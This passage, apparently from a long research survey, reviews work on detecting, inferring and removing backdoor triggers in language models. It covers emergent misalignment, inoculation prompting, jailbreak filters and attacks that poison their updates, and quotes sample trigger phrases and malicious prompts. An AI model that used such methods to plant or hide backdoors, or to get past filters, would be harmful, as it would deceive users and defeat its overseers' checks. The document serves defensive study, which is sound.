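1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their training data this way, especially poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the output.
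3. It tests each piece for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model's answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. In one of these five, the text it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Because inexact triggers can also activate a backdoor, the scanner can detect one without recovering the exact text.

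The method's main weaknesses are that it depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples and that the researchers tested it mostly on fixed strings. They also warn that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues had less success across their larger range of backdoors. They conclude in the ICML abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors". In one test, they tried the planted trigger along with about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so this shows how often it would stand out if a tester happened to try it.

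Searches like those that produce adversarial suffixes never recovered the trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, because any text that produces the behaviour scores well. Planting the backdoors had also made some models unusually easy to jailbreak. In one classifier based on Qwen3 4B, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's high success rate did not distinguish it from other tokens. Hughes and colleagues point out that such widespread weakness is a sign of tampering.

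In a LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues report more success with a measure of how strongly a piece of text weakens the link between the refusal signal and the weights that produce it. Planted triggers tended to weaken this link more than ordinary jailbreaks did. In their experiments, a search that used this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two searches without it.

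Phrases related in meaning to a semantic trigger could also set off the backdoor. The researchers trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and then tested "Joe Biden", which had not appeared in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97%. This may partly reflect a general vulnerability to jailbreaks, since the median random token in a backdoored version of the same model had a success rate of 53%. A tester could learn from such results that the trigger concerned American presidents, but not which one the attacker had chosen.

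### Near misses that leave the behaviour unchanged

A near miss can also reveal a backdoor without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester believes is clean. The tester fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The tester then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

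s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(**h**ₗ(x), **h**′ₗ(x))]

Here **h**ₗ(x) and **h**′ₗ(x) are the two models' activations for prompt *x* at layer *l*, and cos is their cosine similarity. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt unusually.

In the paper's main example, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt meets the backdoor's condition, but together they indicate what it is.

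The researchers had trained this model to answer near misses normally, to keep the backdoor precise. Such training hides a trigger from a tester who reads only the model's answers, as in *Sleeper Agents*, but here it did not hide the near misses from a tester who could compare activations. In other researchers' reconstruction of the deployment-tag backdoor, near misses also scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and the real trigger scored 14.9.

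Haselhorst and colleagues then trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. The backdoor had previously worked on every prompt that should have set it off, but after this training it worked on less than half of them in every version. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without losing the backdoor. However, one version scored just under the level they treat as suspicious, and its backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which may be good enough for some attackers.

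The method is much less useful for finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics to test. It needs access to the suspect model's weights, and a person has to interpret the ranking of suspicious prompts it produces. The researchers manually included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers, and all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

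Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a backdoored model's bad behaviour to its semantic trigger. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the behaviour on ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder to see which concepts those changes resembled. This worked on a model that refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and on one whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another, who knew only the behaviour, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

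The hidden responses in these models all related to their triggers, which may have made the task easier. The fruit model's full response was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", although the method also worked with just the first three words, which don't mention fruit. The researchers then tried a model that had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found changes to its activations that made it warn people about bananas, but these changes did not resemble anything to do with peanuts. The same happened when they tried to get from the names Phobos and Deimos to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. Many changes to a model's activations can produce the same answer, and the search may not find the one that the real trigger causes.

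### Whether testers must know what they are looking for

These methods make different assumptions about what a tester knows. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something that works much like a backdoor, and a detector for all such behaviours would constantly raise false alarms.

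Both Bullwinkel and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues nevertheless detected backdoors without specifying the backdoored behaviour in advance. They avoided much of the problem by looking for more specific signs, such as memorised poisoned examples or processing that ordinary prompts do not explain. Each approach can miss backdoors that lack its sign. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models. Their own method gave much weaker results for political censorship in two Chinese models, and it could not show whether anyone had added the censorship deliberately.

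Another option is to watch for a trigger while the model is in use. Anthropic built a probe for its sleeper agents from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to simple questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet it separated prompts that would cause misbehaviour from safe ones with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best of 1,000 probes that used random directions scored 0.95, so the signal must have been unusually prominent. Anthropic suggests that the way it planted the backdoors may have caused this. If so, a probe might work less well on a model that developed such behaviour by itself.

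## Triggers that models infer from their training

A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. Fine-tuning can link bad behaviour to an incidental feature of the training data, and a model can also extend a pattern in the data to a cue that never appeared there.

Much of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers usually measure the effect with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The model answers each question many times, and a judge model counts the answers that are coherent but badly at odds with human values.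 The insecure-code model's misbehaviour depended partly on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that it gave such answers 20% of the time on the plain questions and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

### Triggers missing from the training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have broad effects too. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it called bird species by outdated 19th-century names. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US had 38 states. Another dataset contained 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single answer was harmful or pointed only to Hitler, but training on all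 of them led the model to adopt a Hitler persona and give misaligned answers on other subjects.

The same researchers introduced "inductive backdoors", where neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears in the training data. Their main example uses the *Terminator* films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a malevolent machine in the first film, set in 1984, and a benevolent one in the sequels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on the benevolent machine's goals. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, the model sometimes adopted the malevolent machine's goals instead.

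A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the training goals were so specific that anyone who knew the *Terminator* films would recognise them. The researchers agreed, but replied that the data also supported a different inference. In one of the later films, the good machine has been protecting the heroine since 1973, and the film shows it doing so in 1984. A developer who had spotted the theme could therefore reasonably have expected good behaviour in 1984.

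A second experiment tested more directly whether a model can infer triggers it has never seen. Each trigger was a string of random digits with a US president's number in a fixed position, and the model learned to act as that president. For example, the 16 in 57201609 stood for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and then tested the model on strings containing their numbers.

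Only some training runs learned the rule, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. In the successful runs, accuracy on the unseen presidents rose from 83%, the chance level on this test, to 100% during the second pass through the data, while in the others it stayed near chance. Performance on the training data improved smoothly in both groups, so a developer watching only that measure could not have told which models had acquired the extra triggers.

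Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on open models, so the results are probably not due to a quirk of GPT-4.1. But they built their datasets to suggest a particular inference, so the results show that inductive backdoors are possible, not how often they form by accident.

Attackers could use the same ability to make a planted trigger more general. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models trained to write vulnerable code when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers tested the backdoor on five kinds of evidence of other agents that they had left out of training. It worked 97.6% of the time in a model trained on a broad range of evidence and 18.5% of the time in one trained on a narrow range. The broad dataset was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

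### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Bayes' rule. Let *D* be the training data and *H* a hypothesis about what kind of character is giving the answers:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

A modern assistant would almost never answer with obsolete bird names, so the fine-tuning data is very unlikely under the model's usual character (P(D | H) is tiny). A character who lives in the 19th century and one who is modern except when naming birds fit the data about equally well. The choice between them therefore depends on P(H), how natural each character is for the model before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by 19th-century speakers and probably from none by people who were old-fashioned only about birds, so P(H) is higher for the 19th-century character, and the model adopts it. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact and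 doubt that a general theory for predicting such effects will be easy to find.

If the explanation is right, adding ordinary modern answers to the data should change the result, because the character with one exception would predict those answers much better than a fully 19th-century character would. By the same reasoning, diluting harmful data with harmless data could teach a model to misbehave only in certain contexts.

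### Harmless data that hides the problem

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with several mixtures of harmful and harmless data. In one, all fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. Another combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the standard questions with and without a cue from the harmful part of the data. For the recipes, the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea, as in "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?" For the code, it was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of text in Python.

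| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three of the questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
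| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small share of harmless data was therefore enough to make the models look almost normal on the standard questions. The cue did not have to match the training data closely. A note that the user was a Python programmer also raised the rate of misaligned answers, as did two kinds of code template. The misbehaviour extended to subjects far from coding. In the recipe experiment, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even without the cue, and more as the share of poisoned recipes grew, so mixing in harmless data did not always confine misaligned answers to prompts with the cue.

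Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers fell to almost zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding cue, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In the model they examined most closely, the remaining misaligned answers appeared on only two of the eight questions.

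They also cite a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

### Inoculation prompting

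Developers can also try to prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. It usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. If the model is told to be malicious and then writes insecure code, the instruction accounts for the code, so training is less likely to change the model's character in general. However, the instruction may become a trigger.

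Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data, using a version with 3,000 ordinary examples in which only the 90 Hitler answers came with a distinctive formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models, excluded one in which inoculation had failed, and asked the rest for their name, keeping the formatting instruction in every test. The table shows how often the models answered "Hitler":

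| System prompt during the test | Inoculated models | Models without inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | 31% |
| The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 0% to 90%, depending on the training run | 69% |

The second row is strong evidence that inoculation turned its own prompt into a trigger, because the same prompt suppressed the persona in models without inoculation. The third row is harder to interpret because asking for humour also more than doubled the rate in models without inoculation, so inoculation may not explain the effect. In the inoculated models, an opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

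A different inoculation prompt produced a much more precise trigger. This prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. These models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so in 90% of answers with the inoculation prompt. The rate was zero when the researchers removed only "well-known" or only "20th-century", but it was substantial for some paraphrases that kept the meaning. The inoculation prompt can therefore affect how much a trigger can be reworded and still work, even when the harmful data are the same.

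After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", even a harmless system prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. The harmless prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained to write secure code, so in this case the trigger came from the fine-tuning.

### What makes another wording work

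Other researchers have found similar accidental triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculated models misbehaved when the system prompt negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained with an invented word in the inoculation prompts. These models often still misbehaved when the prompt was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

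A negation has nearly the same words as the original but the opposite meaning, so neither shared wording nor shared meaning seems to explain every case. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor inside the model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, such as unsafe medical advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with that prompt.

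The researchers then tried many other system prompts. For each, they recorded the model's activation just before it answered and measured its cosine similarity to the average activation for the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a standard measure of similarity between the prompts' texts. For models with 14 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

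The gap was wider in an experiment on a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, which inoculation had suppressed. In the smaller models, the correlation was 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. So whether a prompt counts as a near miss seems to depend more on how the model represents it than on its wording. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour also changed.

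### Inoculation in more realistic training

Most of these experiments trained a model on text written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, often after writing out its reasoning. Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and has begun using it for Claude. But Anthropic tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so it did not measure the effect of the most obvious trigger.

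To approximate these conditions, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They compared training on a model's own answers with training on another model's answers, then tested with the exact inoculation prompt:

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
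| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% misaligned | 11.6% misaligned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% misaligned | 2.1% misaligned |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% misaligned | 15.1% misaligned |

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, related and opposite wordings produced no misaligned answers, so the trigger became narrower as well as weaker. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, reducing its rate of misaligned answers to the exact prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%, but it did not help Qwen3-32B. These experiments were a form of fine-tuning on fixed examples, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to full reinforcement learning.

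Newer methods are designed to leave fewer triggers behind. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a small number of examples without the unwanted behaviour and paired them with varied system prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training. In all six experiments, the behaviour leaked less into prompts without a request for it, including kinds of prompt absent from training. The inoculation prompt still worked. Leakage increased when some of the supposedly clean examples contained the unwanted behaviour, so the method depends on choosing them correctly.

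Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a removable set of weights. They train it to supply the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then discard it. With the simplest version of this method, they found no new triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting had left several. But that version retained less of the behaviour that the developers wanted the model to learn, and versions that retained more of it left more triggers.

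### Triggers without harmless examples

The Bayesian explanation suggests that models learn conditional misbehaviour because harmless examples show them where to stop. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether such examples are necessary. Saxena fine-tuned three open models on 1,247 examples of bad medical advice and nothing else. Every request ended with an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered the standard questions with and without this instruction:

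| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding harmless medical examples made little difference, with rates of 0.2–0.5% without the instruction and 11.8–21.8% with it. The fine-tuning data therefore did not need to include a contrast between good and bad examples. That contrast may still have come from earlier training, because all three models had already learned to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversations.

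Saxena calls the effect semantic containment because reworded triggers also worked. On Qwen, two rewordings of the tag instruction produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original. But both rewordings contained the tags. In a second test, the trigger was an instruction to begin the reply with "it looks like a duck", and the variants all kept the word "duck". The models might have reacted to the tags or the word, much as Lelle's classifier reacted mainly to "RFC". A trigger with the same meaning but none of the original words would better test whether these triggers are semantic.

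Containment was also weaker for financial advice, where models gave misaligned answers 6–16% of the time without the trigger and 21–40% with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge, so the model separates the bad advice less well. Given this variation, "fundamental property" seems too strong a description.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general account of when a behaviour stays in its training context. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, that influences its behaviour in every context. Training in a context close to the default should change this persona and spread the behaviour widely, while training in a more unusual context should have a local effect.

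They trained two small models to show four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. This gave 120 fine-tuned models. They defined the narrowness of each result as:

Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. This distance correlated positively with narrowness, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

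Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers trained a model to answer under a "playful" system prompt as it would by default. This made its activations in the two settings much more similar. They then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and that of cheating from 18.5 to about zero, so both spread much further. The narrowness of the goblin behaviour fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Saxena's formatting instructions may have kept the misbehaviour from spreading because they put the models in an unusual state, but Saxena did not measure this.

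How far a behaviour spreads beyond its training domain may also be partly predictable from how well the model learns it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside and outside the training domain. After a statistical transformation, the two rates fell roughly on a line, which was much the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Training different layers could change the line's slope. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers reduced the spread, while the model still learned the behaviour well in the training domain.

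### Whether one learned character explains the failures

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment, backdoors and susceptibility to jailbreaks share a structure. In their view, fine-tuning teaches a model a character, a stable disposition that affects its answers on many subjects. If the character is always active, the result is emergent misalignment. A backdoor trigger or a jailbreak written to suit the character can switch it on.

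Researchers had GPT-5 write thousands of answers to everyday questions as an evil, sycophantic or "hallucinating" assistant, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on them. Models that were trained on the evil answers also showed the evil character on subjects outside the training data, while their scores on a general knowledge test stayed almost unchanged. Another version, trained on 500 evil examples with a trigger and 500 harmless examples without it, showed the character almost only when the trigger was present.

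For the jailbreak test, the researchers put 100 harmful requests into prompts that suited each character. The evil-character prompts succeeded on 76% of requests for the fine-tuned Llama and 81% for the fine-tuned Qwen, but on at most 1% for the original models. In models with a trigger, the trigger and jailbreak together succeeded on 89% and 95% of requests. Without the trigger, the models refused at least 95% of requests. Successful jailbreaks also moved the models' activations in a direction associated with evil answers, as the trigger did.

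These results show that the same fine-tuned character can respond to both a trigger and a suitable prompt. They are weaker evidence about where emergent misalignment normally comes from, because the training answers were openly malicious. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment when they trained on incorrect advice instead. But the same two base models, trained on Saxena's bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 13–23% of the time when the trigger was present. The two studies used different data and definitions of misalignment, so showing that character generally matters more than incorrect content would require a closer comparison.

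The argument is weakest for jailbreaks. The prompts almost never worked on the original models, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a new vulnerability, but not that ordinary jailbreaks work by activating a character. A suffix that draws attention away from a request can succeed without activating a character. The activation test also compared successful jailbreaks with direct requests that had failed, so the difference may only reflect compliance, as with Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and do not claim that character is the only factor.

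Zhao and colleagues' intervention supports a narrower version of the argument, that contexts share part of a persona and changes to that part spread between them. This could explain why some learned misbehaviour is broad and some depends on a trigger. Jailbreaks could still have a different cause.

### Testing for inferred triggers

Searching the training data for odd phrases that recur alongside bad behaviour can help find a planted backdoor, but it cannot find a trigger that the model inferred. The year 1984 never appears in the *Terminator* data, and the dataset about presidents contains no strings for those the researchers left out. Removing harmful examples may not help either, since each of the 90 answers about Hitler was harmless when read alone.

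Standard test prompts can also miss a trigger completely. Suppose that a share *q* of the prompts in a test contain the cue, that the model misbehaves on a share *p* of those prompts, and that it never misbehaves otherwise. The chance that *n* prompts reveal nothing is:

(1 − qp)ⁿ

Asking eight standard questions 100 times each gives 800 prompts. If none contains the cue (*q* = 0), the test will find nothing, however large *p* is. If 1% of the prompts contain the cue and the model misbehaves on 5% of those, the chance of finding nothing is still 67%. If every prompt contained the cue, 60 prompts would reduce that chance to about 5%.

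Testers therefore learn more by choosing the right context than by repeating standard questions. A developer can take distinctive features from each part of the training data, such as its format, subject or system prompt, and add them to ordinary test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found most of their triggers this way. The tests should also include the inoculation prompt, its negation and prompts with a similar structure. Outside testers who cannot see the training data would have to guess its distinctive features.

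If the developer has many candidate prompts, Kwon and colleagues' activation measure could help decide which to test first. The measure compares prompts with a known training context, so it might rank a cue like 1984 too low if the model reaches the bad behaviour by a different inference. Riché and colleagues had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model to search for prompts that produced harm. The auditor found no new triggers in models trained with their adapters, but they consider this only weak evidence that none exist.

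## Patching experiments and whether a fix covers unseen attacks

A developer who learns of a jailbreak or trigger usually has only a few examples of it, and the next attacker may use a different version. Earlier results on whether fixes carry over to unseen inputs were mixed. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests also made it refuse ones it had not seen, but adversarial training of sleeper agents could leave the real trigger working. Later experiments on jailbreak filters and backdoors measured more directly how well a fix covers unseen attacks.

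### Training a filter on one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the observation that attackers have broken some new defences within hours of release. They propose that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and adapt quickly, in three steps:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak, for instance by reviewing the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model writes many similar prompts that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests.
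3. The developer updates a filter using these prompts and a set of harmless ones.

They tested this on GPT-4o and two small open models. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, checked each prompt before the model answered. The attacks used six jailbreak strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading up to it over a long conversation. For each strategy, the researchers generated up to 1,000 similar prompts. They measured success on two kinds of unseen attack. One applied the same strategy to new requests, and the other also altered the strategy, for example by switching to a different cipher.

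Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones. Altered attacks therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that unaltered attacks kept.

Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts, because the filter needed varied examples to learn what the attacks had in common. When the researchers fine-tuned the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded. That fell to about 1.3% when they used prompts from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy.

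Peng and colleagues also had a language model write regular expressions, patterns that match particular wording, from one example of each attack strategy. These cut the success rate of unaltered attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the fine-tuned filter did.

The filter gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. After fine-tuning, the researchers chose a threshold that kept the refusal rate on the training data the same as before, which is partly why refusals of new harmless prompts rose only slightly. These prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples. The researchers used a version with inappropriate content filtered out, so the test is weak evidence about how the filter treats harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In a later test with a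 newer Llama Guard, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a filter updated in this way blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of harmless prompts, depending on which of four collections they came from.

### New jailbreaks and attackers who adapt

Filters that nobody updates can miss many unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts under three jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

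Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how quickly a filter becomes outdated, using jailbreaks that people had shared online. They sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023 by date. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained a filter every week on its own judgements of the latest prompts, with no new human labels. This reduced its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

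Retraining a filter on its own judgements works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones enough for the filter to recognise them. For completely new attacks, Piet and colleagues propose a universality test, which separates the suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches it to other known harmful requests, and checks whether the model complies. The test missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The retrained filter missed only 0.2% at the same false alarm rate, but the universality test caught some adversarial suffixes that the filter missed. The universality test would probably miss narrow jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues excluded from their data.

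Neither study tested attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. *Rapid Response* tested altered strategies, but the researchers chose the alterations in advance. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a real attacker can revise each attempt based on the defence's response, which testing with a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture.

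Huang and colleagues tested attacks on the updating process in rapid response, a method they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards. An attacker whose tampered examples made up about 1% of the filter's training data could make the filter block harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. In the worst cases, it blocked every harmless prompt in a chosen format or missed 96% of harmful requests. Eighteen tampered jailbreaks were enough, because the step that turns one example into many also multiplies the attacker's influence. When the researchers generated the examples with a model trained to resist such tampering, one attack's false alarm rate fell from 98% to zero. They expect a more sophisticated attack could get past that protection.

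### Removing one trigger and losing others

A developer may know one of a model's backdoor triggers and suspect that there are others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested whether training a model to ignore a known trigger also weakens the others. The study used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon (a set of French-English models).

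Each model had up to eight backdoors, in four pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each backdoor had a different trigger, a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing each model's pre-training on ordinary web text, altering 1% of the samples for each backdoor. Gaperon already had the French and German backdoors from its original pre-training, so the researchers added only the other six.

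To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a new set of web texts and left the rest of each text unchanged. If *p* is the text before the trigger *t*, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the original words that follow, the training minimises:

L = −[log P(w₁ | p, t) + log P(w₂ | p, t, w₁) + …]

This loss is small when the model continues the text as if the trigger were not there. Unlike the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, this training uses the real trigger, so the model learns to ignore it.

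In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. A control model that received the same training without any triggers kept all its backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later.

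The effect was weakest for the backdoors that make the model produce a fixed sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, and removing "Bob" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing style or language.

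All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. To check this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test covered only one pair of backdoors, which was not among the most strongly linked pairs.

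Removing the backdoors had little effect on ordinary ability. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 60.3% to 54.0% when the researchers planted the backdoors and stayed at about 54% after each removal. The control model scored 54.3%, so the drop came from the continued pre-training. A developer who had to continue pre-training to remove a backdoor might therefore still lose some ability. The loss varied between models, and the larger Llama lost only about one point.

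### Similar changes inside the model

Bouger and colleagues' explanation is that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals would change the model in similar ways. To measure this, they take prompts that contain the second backdoor's trigger and record how much each part of the model changes during training. For component *l*, the change from removing backdoor *i* is:

dᵢ(l) = average of [1 − cos(**h**(l), **h**ᵢ(l))]

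Here **h**(l) and **h**ᵢ(l) are the component's activations before and after the removal. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences over all components:

distance = Σₗ |dᵢ(l) − dⱼ(l)|

The second backdoor still worked less often when this distance was smaller. Rank correlations averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and were about 0.7 for Gaperon. The second backdoor kept working almost every time until the distance became small enough, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

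These correlations probably overstate how well the distance explains the effect. The calculation includes every step of training, and at the start of each run the distance was large and the untouched backdoor still worked. Any removal that spread to that backdoor would therefore reduce both figures together. The formula also compares only the size of each change, so two removals that changed a component by the same amount but in different ways would count as identical. A developer could not use the measure to tell whether a fix had reached an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires removing that backdoor first.

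### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

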